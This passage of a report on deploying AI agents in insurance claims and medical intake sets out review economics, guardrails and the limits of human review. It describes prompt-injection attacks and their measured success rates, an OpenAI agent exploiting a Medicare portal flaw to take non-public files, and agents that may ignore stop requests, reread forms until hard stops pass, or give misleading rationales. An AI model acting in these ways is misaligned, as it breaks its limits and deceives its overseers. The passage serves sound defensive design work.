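where β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the answer is all or nothing: review everything when h is greater than r, and otherwise review nothing. If errors do spread and h is below r, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (r − h) / (2βh), provided that this is less than 1. In the book's example of a low-stakes agent, h is a third of the review cost, and the best choice is to review about a fifth of actions. When h reaches four-fifths of the review cost, it is best to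 review roughly nine-tenths. The formula has no equivalent of c, so it assumes that reviewers catch everything. Even so, it gives a reason to check some of the payments that fall below the break-even point.

### Why the same sum misleads for refusals

Suppose now that the agent refuses 1,000 claims of £2,000 each, and that 3% of the refusals are wrong. Thirty people with valid claims get nothing. Suppose also that 10% of them appeal, and that everyone who appeals wins. Reviewing all 1,000 refusals would cost £25,000 and catch 24 of the 30 mistakes, which would give claimants £48,000 that the policy owed them. By the test above, review is clearly worth it. But the insurer's own accounts give a different answer:

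| | No review | Every refusal reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals sent out | 30 | 6 |
| Insurer pays after review finds a mistake | £0 | £48,000 |
| Insurer pays after an appeal | £6,000 | £1,200 |
| Cost of reviewing | £0 | £25,000 |
| Total cost to the insurer | £6,000 | £74,200 |
| Valid claims that stay unpaid | £54,000 | £10,800 |

Review leaves the insurer £68,200 worse off. The gap grows with claim size, so review doesn't break even at any size. The cost of handling appeals, which is not in the table, would narrow the gap only slightly.

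Even an insurer that wanted to treat claimants fairly could go wrong, because it sees only three successful appeals in 1,000 refusals. It might conclude that its error rate is 0.3%, put that into the formula, and get a break-even claim of about £10,400. It would then stop reviewing most refusals, believing that nearly all of them were correct.

General rules for agents can also miss the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should escalate if its probability of success falls below a threshold (see "Testing before launch and widening autonomy in stages"), if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under that rule, a confident agent could keep refusing claims without escalating, because a refusal spends nothing and the right to appeal makes it look reversible.

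A 10% appeal rate is realistic for some health plans and far too high an estimate for others. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024, and plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. This does not mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong, because some reversals may reflect paperwork missing from the first request, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

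On HealthCare.gov, where Americans buy individual health cover, appeals are much rarer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted about 85 million refused in-network claims and roughly 263,000 appeals, or 0.3%. If people with valid claims appealed at that rate, and 3% of refusals were wrong, an insurer would send about 11,000 refusals for every wrongly refused claimant who appealed. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that confusing letters discourage people from appealing. Appeals are also rare because many people do not know their rights. In a 2023 survey cited by KFF, only 40% of consumers believed they could legally appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

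### The approve-only rule

The insurer should apply the approve-only rule to payments as well as coverage checks, so that the system pays claims within limits the insurer sets and a person decides every possible refusal. Those limits cap what the insurer can lose on a wrong payment, whereas a wrong refusal costs the claimant, saves the insurer money, and usually stays hidden.

The rule works only if refusal is defined broadly, as in Medicare Advantage, to include partial approvals and harmful delays. By that standard, the adjuster had to decide the £210 deduction for the dry cupboard in the burst hose example, but the agent could subtract the £250 excess itself because the policy fixes that amount. An agent that closes a claim because the customer hasn't replied, or leaves it in a fraud queue with no deadline, is also refusing it in practice.

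Many US health insurers similarly pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review clinical denials, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*. A group of insurers also pledged to give more approvals in real time by 2027, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Both pledges are voluntary. For claims more generally, *AI Claims Decisioning Framework 2026*, from the insurance software vendor Decerto, describes an "approve path" on which routine US claims can close without a person handling them, while other claims take a separate route.

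The approve-only rule protects more people than the laws on medical necessity do. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons HealthCare.gov plans gave for refusing in-network claims in 2024. Administrative problems, such as missing information, made up 25%, and many of those refusals do not legally require a clinician. Sending a refusal to a person does not guarantee that it is correct, though. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* says human reviewers and older algorithms already make many wrong decisions about claims.

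### Objections to the rule

The rule can invite fraud. Once people learn that claims below £1,000 are paid automatically, some will submit claims for £950, and the error rate just under the limit will rise. If it reached 10%, the break-even claim would fall from £1,040 to about £310. The insurer should therefore check some small claims at random, so that no claim amount is sure to avoid review. At the £25 per check used above, checking one in twenty costs an average of £1.25 per claim. The insurer should also limit how much one customer can receive automatically in a year, and recalculate the payment limit as the error rate changes.

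Fraud screening can continue under the rule, provided that a person makes any refusal that follows. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that Swiss Re's claims tool produced more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, although an alert is not proof of fraud. Checks that can end in a refusal save money. KFF reports that prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. Some overpayment will remain, and other customers will pay for it through their premiums. That cost is spread over many people, whereas a wrong refusal can leave one household without a kitchen floor.

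Delay is a harder problem. A claimant whose case waits in a queue for a month goes a month without the money, whatever the system calls it. Suppose an agent escalates 80 cases a day and the reviewers can decide 72. After 30 working days, 240 cases are waiting, and a new one takes more than three days to reach a reviewer. Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Deciding those at ten minutes each would take a person about 680,000 hours, though the law already requires a clinician for many of them.

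*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue. If the load gets too high, the deployer should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. For claims, the first two options mostly move the wait to an earlier step, so the insurer needs more reviewers. It could also set a deadline after which it automatically pays small household and motor claims unless there is a specific sign of fraud, so that delay would cost the insurer money.

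Letting reviewers hurry to clear the queue would be a mistake. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level. An adjuster who confirms a proposed refusal every 20 seconds has moved refusals from level 2 to close to level 4.

The rule doesn't apply when an approval can itself do harm. Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* quotes a statement from AHIP, the trade group for US health insurers, that lists "unproven or unsafe treatments" among the main reasons for denials but gives no separate figure for them. If an agent approves a risky spinal operation that the patient doesn't need, the patient bears the harm and no one can undo the surgery. The surgeon is also responsible for the operation's safety, so the insurer's check is not the only protection,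 but the argument for automatic approval no longer applies. An insurer should limit automatic approvals to treatments that do little harm if unnecessary, such as physiotherapy, and send riskier ones to a clinician even when the agent would approve them.

In medical intake, an agent could move a patient's appointment earlier by itself, because a mistake usually wastes one clinic slot. Moving an appointment later should require a clinician's decision. The agent's freedom to move appointments earlier still needs a limit, to contain over-triage (rating patients as more urgent than they are).

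## Building the guardrails

An approve-only rule or a payment limit works only if something outside the language model enforces it, because a model can miss its instructions or follow instructions from someone else. An insurer needs several controls because each covers a different failure. In the burst hose claim, a payment limit would not catch a misread invoice date, and a date check would not catch a payment to the wrong bank account. The controls below are in roughly the order they apply to a case.

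### Input checks

Before the agent reads anything, ordinary software can reject unreadable files, confirm the sender's identity and flag invoices the insurer has already paid. These checks cost little to run and catch honest mistakes as well as fraud, but they don't establish that what a document says is true.

Forged photographs and invoices need other defences. An insurer can ask policyholders to take photographs inside its own app, compare them with pictures from earlier claims, and compare the date stored in the file with the date of the loss. To check an invoice, it can phone the plumber on a number it found independently. None of these checks will catch a genuine photograph of somebody else's kitchen. Honest customers also sometimes fail them, for example when a messaging app strips the date from a picture. The approve-only rule therefore applies here too, and a failed check should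 send the claim to a person.

A document can also contain instructions to the agent that a human reader would not notice. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the insurer's instructions and the document's text together and cannot reliably tell them apart. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured such attacks on five small Qwen models in simulated applications. Without a guardrail, direct attacks, which are placed in the user's own request, succeeded 57.9% of the time, and attacks hidden in material the agent retrieved succeeded 22.3% of the time. The success rate for direct attacks ranged from 40.3% to 74.4% across models, so an insurer should measure its own system rather than rely on the average. The tests did not cover forged evidence.

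Filters can remove invisible text and flag sentences that look like commands. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends such filters but says input controls will only partly reduce the common risks. A more secure design gives each document to a model that has no tools and can return only a few fields, such as date, amount and supplier. A hostile invoice could still make that model report a false amount, as an ordinary forgery could, but neither could make it send a payment. The insurer pays for an extra model call and loses any detail that doesn't fit the fields.

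### Data access and tool permissions

The agent handling the burst hose claim needs one customer's policy and one claim's documents. The insurer can give it credentials that open only those records and expire when the claim closes. Security engineers call this least privilege, and it limits the damage from an attack, a bug or a bad decision by the model.

The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the risk of broad access with a hypothetical procurement agent that can use finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alarm because the agent has permission to take them. The guidance also recommends checking permission for every action, since a decision made when the system started may no longer be right.

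Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending exploited a flaw in an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 and retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

Limits on data work in the same way. In Singh and Bhowmick's underwriting prototype, the models that process names and driving records run on the insurer's own machines, and the cloud models receive only anonymised scores. The program removes the sensitive fields before passing a case to the cloud, and the network blocks the route they would take. The prompts repeat the restriction, but the other two controls still work if a model fails to follow its prompt.

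Strict permissions can stop most attacks, but they also block legitimate work. When Sankar and colleagues let their agents read the customer's own records and public data but change nothing, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of hidden attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The agents also completed only 12.5% of their legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%, because many tasks required a change to a record. In the medical application, these permissions even blocked patient registration. In telecoms, where few tasks needed changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. An insurer might therefore be able to use read-only permissions for policy enquiries and lookups with little loss of legitimate work, but payments need more selective permissions.

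Tool permissions do not cover what the agent writes. Attacks that did harm through the reply itself still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. Five kinds of medical attack, including ones that manipulated a diagnosis or made the agent ignore an allergy, still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time. This gap is serious for medical intake because bad advice can hurt a patient without any tool call.

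People also set permissions wrongly. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked users to review changes to cloud access rules. On the hardest task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when a tool described in plain language exactly which requests the rules allowed. A deployer should review that kind of description, and test some requests that ought to fail, before trusting its permission settings.

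The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, that excludes much of claims handling and nearly all medical intake, which depend on financial and health data. The advice isn't binding, but a deployer that uses agents for other tasks needs to explain why its controls justify it.

### Output in a fixed form

A schema is a fixed form that the model's output must fit, with named fields, permitted types and, if the designer adds them, permitted ranges. Singh and Bhowmick check every agent's output against a schema before other agents can use it, so a reply with a missing field fails the check instead of causing an error in the pricing step. Such failures can be common. Of the 1,702 tool calls that Sankar and colleagues stopped in one set of tests, 551 did not match the agent's tools, nearly all because agents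 in the telecoms tasks called functions that only the customer's phone could perform.

Schema validation can't catch a wrong value in a valid format. If the agent reads 3 April as 4 March, the date is still valid. Range checks can catch gross errors, such as a repair estimate of £210,000 for a kitchen floor, and comparing fields can catch a few more. For example, software can flag a conflict if an invoice is dated before the policy began but the customer reported the loss the same evening.

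Schemas cost little to run, but a badly designed one creates errors. If a schema requires a date and the invoice has none, the model may invent a plausible one. Every field should accept "not found", and a person should review any case where a missing value affects the decision.

### Hard stops: a worked example

Singh and Bhowmick built their prototype around hard stops, but language models process the submission first. One model cleans it up and another extracts the fields of a standard application form. Three more score the property or vehicle fleet, the location or drivers, and the business, and a cloud model merges the scores. The compliance step then runs the hard stops, and afterward a language model judges the softer rules.

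Six of the ten rules are hard stops, including limits of 20 vehicles in a fleet and $10 million of insured value at one location. The other four produce warnings, for example about an unrenovated building more than 40 years old. A warning lowers the system's confidence score without stopping the case.

The result of the compliance check determines where a submission goes next. A submission that passes moves on to coverage analysis and pricing, and one that fails goes to a human underwriter. If the result is contradictory, the program repeats the check once with a fuller prompt, then escalates the submission unless it passes. The pricing model never receives a failed submission because the program has no route that would send it there. If the rule were only an instruction in a prompt, the pricing model would receive the submission and would have to follow the instruction not to price it.

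The designers tested the prototype on 20 invented submissions, using answers set by one expert as the standard. They compared it with a single prompt to Claude Sonnet and with a pipeline that ran the same agents in sequence, without tools, and checked compliance only at the end.

| | Prototype | Single prompt | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward approvals | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
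| Hard-stop cases | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Cases with warnings | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Low-confidence cases | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Overall | 70% | 75% | 30% |
| Average time | 269 seconds | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |

The single prompt did slightly better overall and was much faster. But it made one bad error, its only one on a hard stop, when it quoted a $5,200 premium for the courier firm whose main driver had three serious violations, because the violations appeared in free text. The pipeline's perfect score on hard stops means little, since it got every other case wrong.

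The two systems also used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Gemma 2, a small model, judged the prototype's softer rules, while the single prompt ran on Claude, a much stronger model. If the prototype had kept its coded rules and matched Claude on the softer cases, it would have got 16 of 20 right. The test supports using code for clear limits, but it can't establish an error rate because it had so few cases and its simulated lookups returned random data.

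The remaining weak point is that the hard stops rely on fields extracted by a language model. For the rule about drivers, the model must count the violations and decide which ones fall within the three years. The courier's driver had violations in 2021, 2022 and 2023. On an application dated mid-2026, at most one would count, so the rule should not stop the case. The designers ran the extraction model at its least random setting so that it would give the same answer each time, but a model can still repeat a misreading.

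The designers plan to switch to verified outside data, which would fix this if the code took the violations and their dates from the official driving record, calculated the window itself, and escalated any case where the record and the form disagreed. The lookup would add a fee, and driving records require the driver's consent. With hard stops, someone must adjust the limits for each state and keep them current. Hard stops also stop some good risks, such as a well-run firm with 21 vans.

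### Checking the rules with formal logic

Someone also has to make sure that the code applies its rules correctly. Sankar and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their guard examines each action that the agent requests and allows it only if four conditions all hold:

1. at least one permission covers the action;
2. every requirement is met;
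3. no prohibition applies;
4. no check failed because data was missing.

For the burst hose payment, the permission might cover household claims, a requirement might be an adjuster's approval of exactly £1,640, and a prohibition might block payment to any bank account the customer changed that week. If the approval record were missing, the guard would block the payment. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up the policy before it pays.

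The team proved that the guard's decisions always match the logical meaning of its rules, then tested it on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. The agents had the company's policy as text, but without the guard they still carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the guard, they carried out none. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When the guard refused without explanation, they completed 68.9%.

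The proof does not check whether the facts given to the guard are correct or whether the policy was translated correctly into logic. The team used a language model to draft 45 rules for 43 tools, then corrected them by hand. No proof would catch a mistake that the team missed in those rules.

Automatic translation of insurance policies into code is improving, but nobody can yet guarantee that the result is correct. *Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance* (2024) describes generated code meant to calculate the patient's share of costs using co-insurance, which was not in the source text. In *Equitable Access to Justice* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview translated a simplified hospital-cash policy far better than the earlier GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but an October 2026 survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, still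 calls checking the meaning of a translation an open challenge.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) offers a partial check. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times more in meaning than those that passed. But a mistranslation will still pass if the model misreads the clause the same way twice. *interwhen* (2026) presents a proof that code for a refund rule matches the rule's formal statement, but that statement was also translated automatically.

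A logic solver is also stricter than a language model about missing steps. In the legal tests in *Know Your Limits* (2026), models often accepted conclusions that the solver left undecided because the text never stated a necessary assumption. That strictness suits an approve-only rule, but it would send many ordinary claims to a person, since policies and claimants leave many assumptions unstated.

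An insurer can get most of the benefit by hand-coding a few rules on amounts, dates, payees and approvals. A claims expert should test each rule with cases just inside and just outside its limit. Code can compare a loss date with a policy date, but it can't decide whether a hose that dripped for weeks before bursting caused "sudden" damage.

### A second model as checker

A second language model can check things that code can't, such as whether a refusal letter explains the clause it cites. Google's g-AMIE uses a guardrail agent to keep medical advice out of its messages to patients (see "Taking a patient's history"), and one underwriting system pairs its main agent with a critic (see "Underwriting").

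A checker will let some mistakes through and block some correct actions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a model estimates the probability that a proposed action should not go ahead, and the system blocks the action if that probability reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more mistakes but also more correct actions. The deployer should set it using past cases with known answers, and should set it separately for payments and letters because the consequences of an error differ.

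Checkers can also overlook evidence. Sankar and colleagues used the largest of their five models to judge completed conversations against the written policy. When they audited 88 conversations that it had flagged, they found that it had wrongly objected to 18 roaming activations, which were valid because the customer's line was abroad. An insurer can reduce such errors by giving the checker the original invoice instead of the first agent's summary, and by using a different model from the first agent's, since it may not make the same mistakes. Each check adds a model call and some false alarms.

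Another approach monitors confidence across the whole workflow. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* applies it to a July 2026 prototype in which four agents prepare data, build an insurance pricing model, review the work and explain the result. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). The monitor averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the L tokens of an agent's output:

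q = exp[(1/L) × Σ log p]

The result, q, is high when the model assigned high probability to its own wording. A wrong answer can also have a high q, so the method uses trial runs to convert q into an estimated probability that the agent did its task properly.

A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the steps depend on each other with a probability table for each step, then combines the estimates. The final step has a 99% chance of success only if the pricing model, its review and the explanation are all sound. In one example, most steps scored around 80% but the whole workflow scored 55%, a drop that separate scores for each agent would not show.

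The evidence that the monitor detects errors is weak. When the designers made the agents' output more random, the workflow score fell from 87% to 59%, and to 43% when one agent was more random still. They also ran the system with three small language models, ten times each on clean data and once on each of 20 deliberately altered datasets. The reviewing agents noticed problems in 45%, 65% and 90% of the altered datasets, depending on the model, but the monitor's score barely moved:

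| Model | Altered datasets in which agents detected errors | Score on clean data | Score on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

This score appears in the tables as "uncertainty", but a higher value means more confidence. So the most confident model missed the most errors. With Qwen, the dataset with the most heavily corrupted claim counts scored 0.61, slightly above the average for clean data. The monitor's designers say it does not prove correctness. It takes little to run where the model supplies its token probabilities, and a sudden drop in the score may be worth investigating, but a high score does not justify skipping a check.

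A prompt instruction, a checking model and a coded rule give guarantees of very different strength:

| | Prompt instruction | Second model | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None; compliance becomes more likely | None for a single case; tests can estimate how many errors it catches | The action cannot happen, if the facts are right and every action passes through the rule |
| Usual failure | The model overlooks it or follows hostile text | It shares the first model's mistake or blocks a valid case | It reads a wrong field or misstates the policy |
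| Measured example | At least 33 forbidden actions in 1,390 conversations | Reviewing agents caught errors in 45% to 90% of altered datasets | No forbidden actions in the same conversation tasks |
| Vague wording | Can interpret it | Can interpret it | Cannot interpret it |
| Main cost | Almost nothing | Extra model calls and false alarms | Staff to write, test and update it |

An insurer should enforce a limit in code if it can state the limit exactly and breaking it would cause serious harm. A prompt is enough to set the tone of a letter.

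### Payment and rate caps

Caps limit the loss from errors that every earlier control has missed. Suppose the agent may pay up to £1,000 per claim and 40 claims an hour, and staff need three hours to notice a fault and stop it. The most it can lose is

£1,000 × 40 × 3 = £120,000

A daily limit of £50,000 would reduce that further. Code must keep running totals for each customer, for each bank account and overall, because a fraudster can split one large claim into several small ones.

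A simple cap can fail when a payment times out, because the agent may send the same payment again if the bank's system doesn't reply. The guard built by Sankar and colleagues records a reservation before each action runs and keeps it if the outcome is unknown, so the agent can't simply retry. It also ties each human approval to one exact action and lets the agent use that approval only once. If an adjuster approved a payment of £1,640 to the policyholder, the agent couldn't use that approval to send £1,640 to another account or to pay the policyholder a second time.

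Caps don't stop small errors that stay below them, and they don't protect a claimant from a wrong refusal. They also cause delay when claims surge. After a storm, a daily cap of £50,000 would cover only 55 payments of £900, and the remaining claims would wait for staff. A named manager should be able to raise the cap for a stated period, once they have checked that the surge is real.

### Escalation

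Escalation sends a person the cases that other controls stop, along with those where data is missing or the system has low confidence. Low confidence is the least reliable of these triggers, because a model can be confident and wrong. Singh and Bhowmick combine three scores, for confidence within agents (40%), between agents (35%) and in compliance (25%), and escalate a case when the total is below 0.80. A case with full marks on the other two scores would pass with only 0.43 for confidence between agents. Because the total can hide a serious disagreement, a deployer should also set a minimum for each score.

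The escalated file needs the original documents, the rule that triggered the escalation and the evidence for it. The prototype also includes a recommended action, such as a decline. This may influence the underwriter (see "Making human review catch errors"), and in Texas, recommending a treatment refusal may be unlawful.

Blocked agents tend to try again. One model tested by Sankar and colleagues made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. When the guard returned an explanation of what was missing, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, the number of blocked actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. Such explanations are safe if the rule depends on facts that the agent can't change. If the agent extracted the facts itself, telling it which field blocked the case could lead it to reread the form until the answer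 passes. A second reading that removes a hard stop should always go to a person.

Every escalation also costs staff time and makes the customer wait.

### Audit trail

An audit trail lets the insurer find out what happened and who else is affected, although it doesn't prevent errors when a decision is made. If staff discover that the agent misread the plumber's date, they can search for every other claim with an ambiguous date from the same week. To make this possible, the log must include the documents as received, the extracted fields, each tool call with its inputs and results, the versions of the model, prompt and rules, and any changes a person made.

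The log of actions is better evidence than the model's account, because a model can write a persuasive reason that played no part in the decision. In Singh and Bhowmick's prototype, a language model assembles the explanation, while a separate log records the time, inputs, outputs and success of each tool call. Decisions made by code are easier to reconstruct. When Sankar and colleagues replayed their logs, the guard reproduced all 7,720 of its decisions.

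The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents be unable to write to the logs, so that a faulty or hijacked agent can't alter the record. It also warns that the logs grow large and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find. The logs contain health and financial data, so the insurer must restrict access and delete them on schedule. Reviewers also can't detect misuse of excessive permissions from a log in which every entry looks authorised.

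### Off switch

An off switch should revoke the agent's credentials so that it loses access to its tools, because the model may not obey a message asking it to stop. Several people should be authorized to use the switch, including someone on duty whenever the agent is running. Some events, such as a sudden rise in payments to new bank accounts, should trigger it automatically.

Stopping the agent does not recover money already sent or undo the effects of advice a patient has already followed. It also leaves cases half finished. Staff must check every payment whose outcome is unknown before anyone sends it again, and restore an earlier version of the system if an update caused the fault.

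The main drawback of stopping an agent is that its work returns to people. If the agent normally handles 400 claims a day and staff can absorb 100, a three-day stoppage leaves 900 waiting. Separate switches for separate tools reduce the backlog because the insurer can block payments while the agent continues to open claims and collect documents. A clinic can tolerate less delay, so its switch should transfer patients straight to a phone line with enough staff on duty to answer it.

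## Making human review catch errors

Rules that reserve a decision for a person specify who must decide but seldom how carefully, so an insurer can satisfy most of them and still catch few errors. The speed of sign-offs at the US health insurer Cigna and clinician review in WISeR both raise this problem (see "Prior authorization and health-claim denials").

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research and separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. An adjuster makes the first kind of error if she signs a mistaken refusal, and the second if she misses a damaged room that the agent's summary left out. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a review of aviation,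 medical and military studies found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to.

### How many errors reviewers miss

Training does not eliminate reviewers' tendency to accept AI errors. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unchanged recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95%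 confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The average understates the damage on the flawed cases. If the three clean cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

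Checking a draft letter seems even harder. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of them, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

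There seem to be no comparable trials with claims staff. The closest is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a document-checking experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the wrong figures themselves to imitate mistakes that language models make. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors where the figure appeared in the right place but broke one of the definition rules shown on the screen.

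An adjuster might similarly notice a £2,100 estimate copied as £1,200, but miss that the agent applied the wrong exclusion. She should do better than the participants' 31%, since she knows the policy and they had only a short tutorial.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their real jobs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, and readers adopted its error to the patient's detriment in 12 of those. However, these were image-reading systems, and the count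 of 12 is low partly because the AI was seldom wrong.

A trial of a real intake chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying of its output. The trial did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors physicians would catch, because it did not include deliberately planted errors.

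Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a language model's draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed them, but the sixth, who was the least experienced, did not.

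### How staffing sets the autonomy level

Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 cases a day, its agent escalates 20% of them, and a proper review takes six minutes. The daily work is

10,000 × 0.20 × 6 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

Reviewing these cases would take about 29 people working seven hours each. If the insurer employs ten reviewers, they have 70 hours in total, or about two minutes per case. An adjuster can read the agent's summary in that time, but she can hardly open the invoice, the policy and the photographs as well.

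| Reviewers | Minutes available per case | Cases they can review properly | Share of all cases the agent in effect decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 6.1 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 23 | 4.8 | 1,610 | 84% |
| 15 | 3.2 | 1,050 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 700 | 93% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 350 | 97% |

The last column assumes that reviewers examine as many cases as they can and approve the rest unread. Ten reviewers would then approve 1,300 recommendations a day without reading them, on top of the 8,000 cases that the agent openly decides. A hurried look at every case would catch some errors, so the true figure is between 80% and 93%. The insurer's documents would describe the same level 3 system in every row, but whoever set the headcount changed the autonomy level, probably without realizing it.

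The evidence is less certain on how much the catch rate falls as reviewers speed up. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once the analysis adjusted for other differences. Six minutes doesn't guarantee a good review, so the insurer has to measure how many errors its staff catch at the pace they actually work.

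Human review needs enough staff, but TechSpot reports that employment among US claims adjusters fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. A team of 29 that shrank by 21% would have 23 people, who could spend 4.8 minutes on each case. An insurer that can't hire more reviewers could raise the limit for automatic payments, if its error data support that.

### Designs that help

One way to get an independent opinion is to hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Reviewing this way takes longer because she has to work from the file, but it fits laws such as Utah's that require independent medical judgment.

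A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled if she can then change her mind. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer and citations from an AI system that searches medical literature and could keep or revise their first answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

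When the AI was wrong and the physicians had initially been right, they kept their correct answer in 65% of cases and gave it up in the rest. That result matters more than the average for a reviewer whose job is to catch the agent's errors. An insurer could prevent reviewers' correct judgments from being lost this way by sending a case to a second reviewer whenever the first reviewer's initial judgment differs from the agent's recommendation. The second reviewer would see the file without knowing which opinion came from the agent.

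*AI Consilium* (2026) reports a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Average gains like these are little evidence of how often a doctor would have rejected a wrong opinion from the AI.

Showing source evidence beside the summary makes checking faster, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology study, physicians rated whether each citation supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the second group of questions may have been more confusing.

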